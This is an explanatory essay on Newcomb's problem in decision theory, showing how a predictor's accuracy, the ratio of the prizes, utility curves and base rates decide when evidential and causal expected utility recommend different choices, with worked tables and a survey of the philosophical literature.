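# How a predictor's accuracy affects the gap between evidential and causal expected utility

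## The two-box problem and two kinds of expected utility

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of which choices are rational given what a person believes and wants. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor that is usually right has already forecast the choice. If it forecast one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box; otherwise it left the box empty. The agent knows all of this except which forecast the predictor made.

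Decision theorists care about the puzzle because it separates two ways of calculating an act's expected utility that agree about most everyday choices. Evidential expected utility treats the agent's choice as evidence about what the predictor did. Causal expected utility ignores that evidence because the choice can no longer change what is in the box. With the usual prizes, the two calculations favour different acts whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time, though most discussions assume a far more accurate predictor.

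William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore radiation laboratory, devised the puzzle around 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes Nozick calling it "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick wrote about the problem in his doctoral dissertation and then in a 1969 paper, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which set off so much argument that the term "Newcombmania" appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

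Nozick's version differs slightly from the one later writers use. Both of his boxes were opaque, and he asked readers to imagine having "enormous confidence" in the predictor's accuracy without giving a figure for it. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, made one box transparent to simplify the explanation, which doesn't change the structure of the problem. They also gave the predictor a record of 90 percent correct predictions, because calculating expected utility requires a numerical probability.

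Writing M for the million and K for the thousand, the agent's possible winnings are these:

| | Opaque box full (predictor forecast one-boxing) | Opaque box empty (predictor forecast two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Two-boxing** | M + K = $1,001,000 | K = $1,000 |

### States, probabilities and influence

Each column of the table is what decision theorists call a state, a way the world might be that, together with an act, determines the outcome. An outcome's utility is a number representing how much the agent values it. To keep the arithmetic simple, every dollar counts here as one unit of utility. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

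The difficulty lies in the phrase "its probability". The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates it with a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in both cases she would have had more fun not studying, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as equally likely whatever she does. Suppose she has a 90 percent chance of passing if she studies and a 20 percent chance if she does not. Let passing without fun have a utility of 1, failing without fun −8, passing with fun 5, and failing with fun −2. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

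The figures of 90 and 20 percent are conditional probabilities. The probability of a state S conditional on an act A is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of A:

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A), provided P(A) is not zero.

For the student, the conditional probabilities differ because studying helps her pass. But conditional probabilities can also differ when there is no causal influence. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. Before any tosses, the probability that the second toss will land heads is 3/4. Given that the first toss lands heads, that probability rises to 5/6. The first toss doesn't affect the second, but heads on the first is evidence that the coin is two-headed.

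A state can be independent of an act in two ways. It is *probabilistically* independent if learning that the agent performs the act does not change the state's probability. It is *causally* independent if performing the act has no influence on whether the state obtains. In the student's case, both kinds of independence fail. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the choice, since the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. But they are not probabilistically independent of it, since one-boxing is evidence that the million is there. Making the forecast before the choice is only a convenient way to ensure causal independence, and a forecast made in a sealed room at the same moment as the choice would work just as well.

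One act dominates another when it has a better outcome in every state that the choice cannot affect. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it yields K more whether the opaque box is full or empty.

The clause about what the choice cannot affect matters in that definition. Schmidtz and Wright set out a second table for the same problem, with the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". One-boxing gives M in the first column and nothing in the second, while two-boxing gives K in the first and M + K in the second. Neither row is better in both columns, so two-boxing no longer appears to dominate. But the agent's choice affects whether the predictor is correct. If the box is full, taking it alone makes the forecast right and taking both makes it wrong. The columns of the second table are therefore not causally independent of the act, even though an agent who thinks the predictor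 equally reliable about both choices will regard them as probabilistically independent of it. The columns "full" and "empty" are causally but not probabilistically independent of the act.

### Evidential expected utility

Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher, gave the evidential calculation its standard form in a 1965 book, *The Logic of Decision*. In a later text, Jeffrey, in *Decision*, restates the idea: the desirability of an act is the agent's expectation of utility conditional on performing it. In the notation that has since become usual, with u for the utility of an outcome and the sum running over all the states,

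V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S).

V(A) is the average utility of A's outcomes, weighted by the probability of each state given that the agent performs A. It measures how much the agent would welcome learning that they will do A.

The formula does not distinguish between a state that the act causes and one that it merely indicates. Jeffrey's theory doesn't use the concept of causation at all, which has attracted people who find causation obscure or want a simpler theory. The formula also gives the same V for any set of columns, as long as each combination of act and column determines everything the agent cares about. For example, V is the same whether the columns are "full" and "empty" or "correct" and "mistaken".

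### Causal expected utility

The rival calculation comes from a letter that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in May 1972, just after coming across Nozick's puzzle. In the letter, published as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*, he proposes defining expected utility by replacing the conditional probability P(S | A) with the probability of a conditional statement: *if the agent were to do A, S would obtain*. The change makes little difference for the student. Her passing depends on her studying, so "if I were to study, I would pass" is more probable than "if I were not to study, I would pass". The change matters much more for the agent in front of the boxes. The contents do not depend on the choice, so "if I were to take one box, the opaque box would be full" and "if I were to take both, the opaque box would be full" are each exactly as probable as the statement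 that the opaque box is full.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal into a full theory in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they also supplied the letters: V, for value, marks how auspicious an act is, and U, for utility, marks how effective it is in achieving the agent's goals. Their formula is

U(A) = Σ P(if A were done, S would obtain) × u(A and S).

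It assumes that there is always a fact about what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. Lewis doubted this. If nobody tosses a certain coin, there may be no truth about how it would have landed. Lewis's version, which first appeared in 1981, therefore starts from what he called dependency hypotheses. Each of these is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does now. The agent works out how good an act would be under each hypothesis, and then averages over the hypotheses according to how probable each one is. With H for a dependency hypothesis,

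U(A) = Σ P(H) × V(A and H).

The probabilities in this formula are unconditional. The agent does not revise P(H) on the supposition of doing A, and this is the whole difference from Jeffrey. (V still appears inside the sum, but there it measures only how good the act is once a particular causal hypothesis is in place.)

Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a reprint of the 1981 paper, holds that the various causal theories share one idea and differ mostly in emphasis and formulation. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, proves that the two formulas above always agree when it is determinate which outcome each act would lead to and when an outcome settles everything the agent values. Newcomb's problem meets both conditions. Only two dependency hypotheses matter, one for a full box and one for an empty box. If the box is full, the agent would get M by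 one-boxing and M + K by two-boxing. If it is empty, the agent would get nothing by one-boxing and K by two-boxing. These are the two columns of the payoff table, so U here is an average across the columns that uses the same weights for both rows.

### A predictor that is right nine times in ten

Let p stand for the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that its forecast is right given the choice the agent makes, and suppose that p is 0.9 for both choices. The probability that the opaque box is full is then 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. Schmidtz and Wright work through this case, and the evidential calculation runs as follows:

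V(one-boxing) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

An agent who maximises V takes one box, and by a margin of $799,000.

The causal calculation needs a different input, the agent's unconditional probability that the box is full. Call it q. The story does not fix q, but as it turns out this does not matter:

U(one-boxing) = q × M

U(two-boxing) = q × (M + K) + (1 − q) × K = q × M + K

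Two-boxing comes out ahead by exactly K, or $1,000, for every value of q.

| Probability that the box is full (q) | U(one-boxing) | U(two-boxing) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |

The level of U depends on the predictor's accuracy and on what the agent expects to do, because both affect q. An agent who is sure of one-boxing should put q at 0.9, an agent who is sure of two-boxing should put it at 0.1, and an agent who is evenly split should put it at 0.5. The gap between the two acts stays the same, because any change in q changes both rows by the same amount.

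Someone who maximises U can accept every probability used to calculate V, so the disagreement is not about how good the predictor is. Stalnaker illustrates this with a side bet. He writes that after taking both boxes, the agent would be rational to bet that the million is not there, and after taking one box, to bet that it is. The choice therefore changes the odds the agent should accept. Stalnaker thinks this is no reason to choose differently, because a different choice would have changed the fair odds without changing what was in the box.

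In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis treats the two camps as agreeing on the facts but having different conceptions of rationality, "V-rationality" and "U-rationality". Lewis sided with U. Each camp has arguments for its choice of weights, and calculating the expected utilities does not settle which choice is right. The predictor's accuracy affects the two comparisons very differently. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the figure used in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, V rises to $950,000 for one-boxing and falls to $51,000 for two-boxing, so the margin under V grows by $100,000, while the margin under U stays at $1,000.

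The predictor could also be less accurate. Nozick asked for enormous confidence in the predictor, and 90 percent is already a modest reading of that. A shrewd friend might manage 70 percent, and a stranger with a weak hunch perhaps 52. The margin under U would still be $1,000 in favour of taking both boxes. How would the margin under V change as p fell towards 0.5, the accuracy of a coin toss?

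## The accuracy at which the two calculations part

Each percentage point of accuracy that the predictor loses reduces one-boxing's lead under V by $20,000. The lead is $799,000 at 90 percent, $199,000 at 60 percent and $19,000 at 51 percent, and it falls to zero at 50.05 percent. Below that point, an agent who maximises V takes both boxes, as an agent who maximises U does at every accuracy.

### Deriving the threshold

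Let a be the probability that the opaque box is full given one-boxing, and b the probability that it is full given two-boxing. One-boxing pays M if the box is full and nothing if it is empty, so

V(one-boxing) = a × M.

Two-boxing pays M + K if the box is full and K if it is empty, so

V(two-boxing) = b × (M + K) + (1 − b) × K = b × M + K.

The two K terms add up to a single K because a two-boxer collects the thousand either way. Subtracting one line from the other gives

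V(one-boxing) − V(two-boxing) = (a − b) × M − K = dM − K.

Here d is the predictive difference, a − b: how much more probable the million is given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Under U, as before, two-boxing leads by K whatever q, the agent's unconditional probability of a full box, may be:

U(one-boxing) − U(two-boxing) = −K.

The margin under V therefore exceeds the margin under U by exactly dM.

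When the predictor is equally accurate about both choices, a is p and b is 1 − p, which makes d equal to 2p − 1. The quantity dM then rises in a straight line, from nothing at p = 0.5 to the full million at p = 1. One-boxing has the higher V once dM is greater than K, which is to say once d is greater than the stakes ratio r = K/M. Putting 2p − 1 in place of d and solving for p,

p > (1 + r) / 2.

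With the usual prizes, r is 0.001 and the threshold accuracy is 0.5005. At that accuracy, the box has a 50.05 percent chance of being full given one-boxing and a 49.95 percent chance given two-boxing. The difference, a tenth of a percentage point, multiplied by a million dollars is $1,000, which is the amount a one-boxer gives up by not taking the other box.

| Accuracy (p) | V(one-boxing) | V(two-boxing) | One-boxing's lead under V | Gap between the V and U margins (dM) |
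|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0.501 | $501,000 | $500,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.51 | $510,000 | $491,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 | $800,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 | $980,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |

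The lead under U would be −$1,000 in every row because two-boxing is dominant. In problems where neither act dominates, the causal recommendation can also change with accuracy.

The .5005 figure appeared early in the public discussion of the puzzle. Gardner's 1974 Scientific American column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, includes Nozick's comments on readers' letters about an earlier column. Nozick reports that many of the one-boxers had calculated the expected values and concluded that they would take only the opaque box provided the predictor was right with a probability of at least .5005. He says these readers "see no problem at all".

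Five years later, Lewis (1979), a committed two-boxer, published the same threshold in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. Lewis defined "average estimated reliability" as the average of the agent's degrees of belief that the prediction is correct if the agent takes the thousand and that it is correct if the agent declines it. The two conceptions of rationality disagree, Lewis wrote, if and only if this average exceeds (1 + r)/2. Because the condition uses an average, it also applies to a predictor that is better at spotting one choice than the other. Lewis remarked that this is "not a very high standard of reliability", and that even a poor replica of the agent might meet it. Lewis nonetheless thought it rational to take the thousand however reliable the predictor might be.

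The word "estimated" in Lewis's definition matters because p has to be the agent's own probability. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) derives 0.5005 in the same way, but calls it a first attempt. The agent can use a predictor's published success rate as p only if nothing else they know, about themselves or the method of prediction, would change the probability that the forecast is right given each choice. The figures here assume this condition holds.

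### Different values, same advice

The derivation above compares two margins. It is also possible to compare V and U for a single act. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two formulas in a common notation, so that they differ only in the weight each gives to a state. Subtracting the causal formula from the evidential one leaves

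V(A) − U(A) = Σ [P(S | A) − P(S)] × u(A and S).

The sum must run over states that the act cannot affect, such as "full" and "empty". It would give the wrong result for "pass" and "fail" in the exam example, where a causal calculation would not use unconditional probabilities either.

Suppose now that p is 0.6 and that the agent thinks they are equally likely to make either choice. The unconditional probability of a full box is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The formula then gives

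for one-boxing: (0.6 − 0.5) × $1,000,000 + (0.4 − 0.5) × $0 = $100,000

for two-boxing: (0.4 − 0.5) × $1,001,000 + (0.6 − 0.5) × $1,000 = −$100,000.

V is $100,000 higher than U for one-boxing ($600,000 against $500,000) and $100,000 lower for two-boxing ($401,000 against $501,000). Learning that they will one-box would therefore be good news for this agent, worth $100,000, and learning that they will two-box would be equally bad news. The two gaps total $200,000, which is dM for a predictive difference of 0.2.

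The split between the acts is even because the agent is undecided. An agent who is 90 percent sure of one-boxing gives the full box a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. One-boxing would raise that probability only to 0.6, so V exceeds U by $20,000 for that act. Two-boxing would lower it to 0.4, so V falls short of U by $180,000. The total is again $200,000. If c is the agent's probability of one-boxing, the corrections are (1 − c)dM for one-boxing and −c × dM for two-boxing, which differ by dM for any c.

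The calculation cannot be done when c is 0 or 1, because one of the conditional probabilities is then undefined. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model of the world to give every available action a nonzero probability.

The two calculations give different values for any non-zero d, but they rank the options differently only when d is large enough. At p = 0.5003, for example, V is $500,300 for one-boxing and $500,700 for two-boxing. The correlation reduces two-boxing's $1,000 advantage to $400, so an agent who follows V still takes both boxes, but calculates a smaller gain from doing so than an agent who follows U.

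Writers do not always distinguish between problems where the two calculations give different values and problems where they favour different acts. Everitt and colleagues describe the "main structural requirement" of a Newcomb-like problem as a state that the act does not influence but whose probability changes given the act. That requirement alone guarantees different values but not different choices, although they go on to consider the size of the stakes. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009), which constructs a quantum-mechanical analogue of the puzzle, reserves the name "Newcomb-type problem" for decisions in which the two theories prescribe different acts. It adds that wherever causal and conditional probabilities differ, a suitable choice of utilities will produce such a decision. Lewis used the name more broadly. He thought that one could still legitimately call the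 situation a version of Newcomb's problem when the predictor's accuracy is below the threshold, even though every conception of rationality then favours taking the thousand.

The theories agree whenever the predictor does worse than chance, even if it is always wrong. Suppose it is right only 40 percent of the time. Then d is −0.2, V is $400,000 for one-boxing and $601,000 for two-boxing, and two-boxing leads by $201,000. The values under V and U differ as much as they do at 60 percent, but the correlation and the sure thousand now both favour two-boxing.

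A predictor that is always wrong is still as informative as one that is always right. Suppose the rule for filling the box is reversed, so that the million goes in when the predictor forecasts two-boxing. One-boxing is then evidence for the million whenever p is below one half, and the two theories recommend different choices when p is below (1 − r)/2, which is 0.4995 with the usual prizes.

### What the prizes do to the threshold

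The figure of 0.5005 comes from the thousandfold difference between the prizes, not from anything about prediction itself. The next table keeps the smaller prize at a thousand and changes the larger one.

| Prize in the opaque box (M) | M/K | Stakes ratio (r) | Threshold accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.5000005 |
| $1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| $100,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
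| $10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| $2,000 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| $1,000 | 1 | 1 | none |

The theories never disagree in the bottom row. With a perfect predictor, a one-boxer and a two-boxer would each get $1,000, and with any less accuracy, two-boxing is better under V too.

The accuracy at which the two calculations part depends only on the ratio of the prizes, so the puzzle works just as well with small sums. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) presents a version as a short program, with prizes of $10 and $1 and a predictor that is right 80 percent of the time. The program draws a prediction and a choice independently, as if by two fair coins, and then reweights the combinations, giving matches a weight of 4/5 and mismatches a weight of 1/5. The average winnings are then $8 for one box and $3 for two. The $5 difference agrees with the formula, since d is 0.6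 and 0.6 × $10 − $1 is $5. With a perfect predictor the difference would be $9, and at 55 percent accuracy it would be zero.

Neal notes that authors often reduce M/K to 100 or 10, perhaps to make it more plausible that utility is proportional to money. Lowering the ratio raises the threshold, but even at a ratio of 10 it is only 55 percent, an accuracy one might expect from an acquaintance with a decent sense of the agent's character.

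The same arithmetic applies to cases without boxes. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the source of the student example, also includes a fictional case in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility whether or not they have cancer, and having cancer subtracts 10. If the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given not smoking, then V is −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. The difference between the two probabilities, 0.6, is well above the stakes ratio of 1/10. If the probabilities were 0.54 and 0.46, the difference would be only 0.08, and V would favour smoking, at −4.4 compared with −4.6 for abstaining. Someone who followed V would then smoke while still regarding smoking as evidence that they have cancer.

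High stakes can make up for poor prediction, and Everitt and colleagues use this to argue that decisions with Newcomb's structure are fairly common. They give the examples of spouses judging whether their partners are faithful, employers judging whether employees are trustworthy, and parents guessing what their children intend. These predictors are far from infallible, but they often do substantially better than chance. Whether a given case produces a conflict depends on the two numbers in the formula and on whether the agent can still influence the prediction. Newcomb's problem can stipulate that the agent can't, but this is harder to assume about a marriage.

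### When money has diminishing value

The calculations so far treat each dollar as one unit of utility, however many the agent already has. Most people value an extra thousand dollars less once they have a million. Nozick pointed out in Gardner's column that the letter writers ignored this when they calculated their cutoff, and that otherwise "the cutoff probability would be different". The size of the difference depends on the agent's utility curve and starting wealth.

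With a curved utility function the thousand has two values, one when it is all the agent wins and another when it comes on top of a million. Let m be the utility that the million adds to the agent's existing wealth, k₀ the utility that the thousand adds when the opaque box is empty, and k₁ the utility that it adds when the box is full. Measuring utility from the agent's starting position,

V(one-boxing) = p × m

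V(two-boxing) = (1 − p) × (m + k₁) + p × k₀.

Setting these equal and solving for p gives a threshold of

(m + k₁) / (2m + k₁ − k₀).

If k₀ and k₁ are the same, this reduces to (1 + r)/2.

A common choice of utility curve is the logarithm of total wealth, which gives doubling one's money the same value at any level of wealth. For an agent starting with $10,000, the million multiplies wealth by 101, so m is the natural logarithm of 101, about 4.615. The thousand alone multiplies wealth by 1.1, so k₀ is about 0.0953. Added to the million, it raises wealth from $1,010,000 to $1,011,000, so k₁ is only about 0.00099. The threshold is then 0.5053 instead of 0.5005.

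Lewis noted in passing that r would be "perhaps somewhat more" than .001 under diminishing marginal value. With this curve, measuring the thousand by k₀ makes r about 0.0207, roughly twenty times larger, and (1 + r)/2 is then 0.5103. This overstates the change, because a two-boxer at this accuracy has nearly an even chance of finding the million, and the extra thousand then adds almost nothing.

Two-boxing still has the higher U, since the agent prefers more money to less in both columns. Its lead, which was constant before, is now q × k₁ + (1 − q) × k₀ and shrinks as the agent becomes more confident that the box is full.

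Poorer agents have higher thresholds, but not dramatically higher:

| Wealth beforehand | Threshold accuracy with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0.5005 |
| $100,000 | 0.5011 |
| $10,000 | 0.5053 |
| $1,000 | 0.526 |
| $100 | 0.575 |
| $1 | 0.667 |

William Riker, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, suggested in a letter that people who choose differently in Newcomb's problem merely have different utility curves for money. Nozick, who discussed the letter in the same column, replied that these people need not differ in how they choose among ordinary gambles, which is how one would measure such curves. The table gives another reason to doubt Riker's suggestion. On a logarithmic curve, someone with only one dollar would still one-box under V if the predictor were right 70 percent of the time. For V to favour two-boxing at 90 percent, the first thousand dollars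 would have to be worth about eight-ninths as much as the million. That could be true of a person who needs exactly $1,000 by tonight for an operation, but it is hard to believe of two-boxers in general, and Lewis's defence of two-boxing does not depend on it.

Neal treats proportional utility as a convenience, because if an agent's utility is curved, one can alter the sums of money until the differences in utility stand in the original ratios. For the agent with $10,000 and logarithmic utility, keeping the million unchanged would require an extra payment of about $46 when the opaque box is empty and about $4,670 when it is full. That payment could not sit in a transparent box, because its size would reveal what the opaque box contains. Reducing the prizes is simpler. With prizes of $10 and $1, the same agent's threshold is 0.5500, the same to four decimal places as if utility were proportional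 to money.

### Predictors barely better than chance

For a fixed pair of prizes, a weak enough predictor produces no conflict. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives the condition for evidential one-boxing, with x for the small sum and z for the large one: the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing must be higher given two-boxing than given one-boxing, by more than x/z. This is d > r in different notation. Sjölander observes that for any fixed predictor that does better than blind guessing, the difference between these probabilities is positive, so a large enough z will always bring x/z below it.

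Sjölander's paper also uses the ratio x/z to compare the results of imposing different decision theories on a whole population. Under Sjölander's assumptions, a population of two-boxing causal theorists would do better on average than a population of one-boxing evidential theorists if switching between the theories changed the probability of a two-boxing forecast by less than x/z. This change is the causal effect of people's decision theory on the forecast. It can be zero even when d is large, for instance if the predictor relies entirely on age, sex and education and would not detect that everyone had changed their way of deciding. So a predictor can pass the threshold for evidential one-boxing in the existing population even though teaching everyone to one-box would cost each of them the thousand.

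The size of the prize that Sjölander's remark requires depends heavily on the utility curve. When utility is proportional to money, the prize must exceed K/d, which is $50,000 at 51 percent accuracy and $500,000 at 50.1 percent. For the agent with $10,000 and logarithmic utility, the prize must exceed about $126,000 at 51 percent accuracy and about $234 trillion at 50.1 percent, which is more money than anyone could pay.

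Some decision theorists hold that utility has an upper limit, so that beyond some point a larger prize doesn't make the agent appreciably better off. For such an agent, there may be no prize large enough to make V favour one-boxing when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If no prize is worth more than 200 times as much to the agent as the first thousand dollars, V favours two-boxing at any accuracy below about 0.5013, however much money the predictor puts in the box.

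## Hit rates, base rates and track records

The threshold of 0.5005 applies to the probability that the forecast is right *given the choice the agent makes*. Stories about predictors usually supply a different number. The 90 percent record in Schmidtz and Wright's version of the puzzle is a hit rate, the share of all forecasts that came true, and it mixes the predictor's success with one-boxers and its success with two-boxers in proportion to how many of each it has faced. If s is the share of people who one-box, and a and b are again the probabilities of a full box given one-boxing and given two-boxing, then

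hit rate = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b).

The evidential calculation depends on d, which is a − b. Many pairs of a and b produce the same hit rate, so a hit rate of 90 percent does not determine d.

### Why a good record can mean nothing and a bad one something

Suppose 90 percent of people take both boxes, and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everybody. It is right 90 percent of the time, but it never puts the million in the box, so a, b and d are all zero. V is $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, and taking both boxes has the higher expected utility on both calculations.

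Stalnaker thought of this predictor when he first encountered the puzzle. In a recollection that Neal quotes, he did not find a 90 percent success rate mysterious, because he was sure that almost everyone would take both boxes and the predictor could "safely predict that everyone will". He later said he was wrong about how people choose, but he was right that a predictor would need no skill to achieve that record if almost everyone took both boxes.

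Now suppose that 90 percent of people one-box, and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 5 percent of the one-boxers and 4 percent of the two-boxers. Among 1,000 people it is right about 45 of the 900 one-boxers and 96 of the 100 two-boxers, a hit rate of about 14 percent. Yet a is 0.05 and b is 0.04, so d is 0.01, ten times the stakes ratio. V is $50,000 for one-boxing and $41,000 for two-boxing. An agent who maximises V takes one box on the strength of a predictor that is wrong about six times in seven. (If the predictor were right 14 percent of the time about *each* choice, d would be −0.72 and the two theories would agree on two-boxing.)

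The average that Lewis used to state the threshold gives the right answer in both cases, because it weights the two conditional accuracies equally however many people make each choice. For the predictor that always forecasts two-boxing, the average of 0 and 1 is 0.5, just under the threshold of 0.5005. For the predictor with the poor record, the average of 0.05 and 0.96 is 0.505, which is above the threshold. The average works in general because the mean of a and 1 − b is (1 + d)/2. The hit rate equals this average when people split evenly between the choices, or when the predictor is equally accurate about both.

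A hit rate is informative about d when the agent also knows the base rate, which here is the share of people who make the more common choice. A predictor that cannot distinguish one-boxers from two-boxers has an expected hit rate no higher than the base rate, so a long-run hit rate above the base rate means that d is positive. The smallest possible d is then the excess over the base rate divided by the share of people who make the rarer choice. If 90 percent of people two-box, a hit rate of 91 percent implies a d of at least 0.01/0.1, or 0.1, and any hit rate above 90.01 percent implies that d is greater than r. A hit rate below the base rate does not establish whether d is positive, as the predictor that was right 14 percent of the time shows.

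### Levi's objection

According to Neal, Isaac Levi (1975), in *Newcomb's many problems*, took the predictor's high accuracy to mean a high overall probability of a correct forecast. Such a predictor could still be very inaccurate about one of the choices if few people make it. Since the evidential calculation needs the accuracy given each choice, Levi concluded that Newcomb's problem has no determinate solution.

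Schmidtz and Wright describe the objection differently. On their account, Levi pointed out that one natural reading of "right 90 percent of the time" is that 90 percent of the people the predictor expects to one-box do so. The calculation uses a different figure, the percentage of one-boxers whom the predictor expected to one-box. Levi proved that the first figure can be 90 percent without the second being 90 percent.

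Evidential expected utility (V) can favour two-boxing even when 90 percent of each kind of forecast are correct, because V depends on how often each choice was predicted among the people who made it. Suppose a predictor sees a million people, forecasts one-boxing for only 100 of them, and is right about 90 percent of that group and 90 percent of the rest. Then 90 of the 100 take one box, as do 99,990 of the others. Of the 100,080 one-boxers, 90 find the $1 million, and of the 899,920 two-boxers, 10 find it. V is therefore about $899 for one-boxing and $1,011 for two-boxing, so an agent who maximises V should take both boxes.

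The usual reply is to stipulate the accuracy given each choice. Neal regards this as the natural reading because it measures the predictor's skill whatever the proportions of one-boxers and two-boxers. Gallow includes the stipulation in his version of the problem in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays. An evil genius has given the agent an envelope containing a cheque, and the agent must decide whether to pay £1,000. The cheque is for £1,000,000 if the genius predicted payment and for £1,000 if not. The agent is 60 percent sure that the genius predicted correctly given that they pay, and 60 percent sure given that they do not. The genius has played thousands of similar games and was equally reliable whatever the players did. Those details fix d at 0.2, however many people pay.

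Levi's objection therefore succeeds against a problem that states only a single accuracy percentage. It fails against one that states both conditional accuracies, though the agent then needs grounds for believing two figures instead of one.

Wolpert and Benford (2010) contend in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that the arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing presuppose different Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how the probability of one thing depends on another. Neal describes one of their readings as stipulating the accuracy given each choice, and the other as making the choice and the forecast probabilistically independent. Independence would make d zero and remove the disagreement. Neal objects that it would also remove the predictor's skill, which defines the problem. Two-boxers do not need independence, because U ignores the correlation.

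### A predictor made from ordinary categories

Neal argues that someone could build a modest predictor that meets the stipulation using only the statistical differences found between almost any two groups of people. Philosophy graduate students presumably differ from the general population in their fondness for popcorn and their skill at backgammon, and it would be a coincidence if they one-boxed at exactly the same rate. Broad groups like this contain plenty of both one-boxers and two-boxers, so Neal's predictor combines several attributes. It sorts people into sixteen categories by whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. An attribute can help without influencing the choice, as height may do if it is useful only because it indicates a person's sex.

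Neal works through an invented example with two categories of people. The larger contains 80 percent of the population, and 5 percent of its members one-box. The smaller contains the other 20 percent, and 55 percent of its members one-box. So 15 percent of the population one-boxes, made up of 4 percent from the larger category and 11 percent from the smaller.

A simple rule is to forecast whichever choice is more common in the person's category, which means two-boxing for the larger and one-boxing for the smaller. This rule correctly forecasts 11/15 of the one-boxers (0.733) and 76/85 of the two-boxers (0.894). To make the two accuracies equal, the predictor has to randomise, forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9 percent of the larger one. This raises its accuracy on one-boxers and lowers its accuracy on two-boxers until both are 0.770, the highest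 equal accuracy these categories allow.

| Method | Hit rate | Accuracy given one-boxing | Accuracy given two-boxing | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast two-boxing for everyone | 85% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Forecast the more common choice in each category | 87% | 0.733 | 0.894 | 0.63 |
| Randomise to equalise the accuracies | 77% | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.54 |

The randomising predictor has the lowest hit rate of the three, eight points below a method that ignores all differences between people, but it is still far above the threshold. V does not require equal accuracies, and randomising reduces one-boxing's lead by about $87,000. The advantage of randomising is that a single figure can then describe the predictor.

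Forecasting the more common choice in each category can also make no use of what the predictor knows. In another of Neal's examples, one person in ten belongs to a category in which 40 percent one-box, and nobody outside it one-boxes. Two-boxing is more common in both categories, so this rule forecasts it for everyone, with a 96 percent hit rate and a d of zero. If the predictor instead forecasts one-boxing for about 94 percent of the small category and for nobody else, it is about 94 percent accurate for both choices, even though 60 percent of the small category take both boxes.

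The predictor also has to learn how often people in each category one-box. Neal doubts that a survey would be enough, because people's answers to hypothetical questions often differ from what they do when real money is at stake. The alternative is for an unscrupulous predictor to falsely tell a sample of people that they face a real predictor of a certain accuracy, bribe others to pose as earlier participants, and record what the sample chooses. If the results don't support the announced accuracy, the predictor announces a lower one to a fresh sample, and repeats this until it can achieve the accuracy it announces. Neal concedes that the process might never settle above 0.5005, since people may choose differently each time the figure changes, but he thinks this is unlikely.

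A little evidence suggests that choices are predictable in this way. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a small-stakes Newcomb problem after a long series of other questions, and falsely told them that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. Neal reports that the experimenters later found a simple rule using those answers that would have correctly predicted 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. Neal adds that these rates are probably overestimates, because the experimenters chose and scored the rule on the same 40 people.

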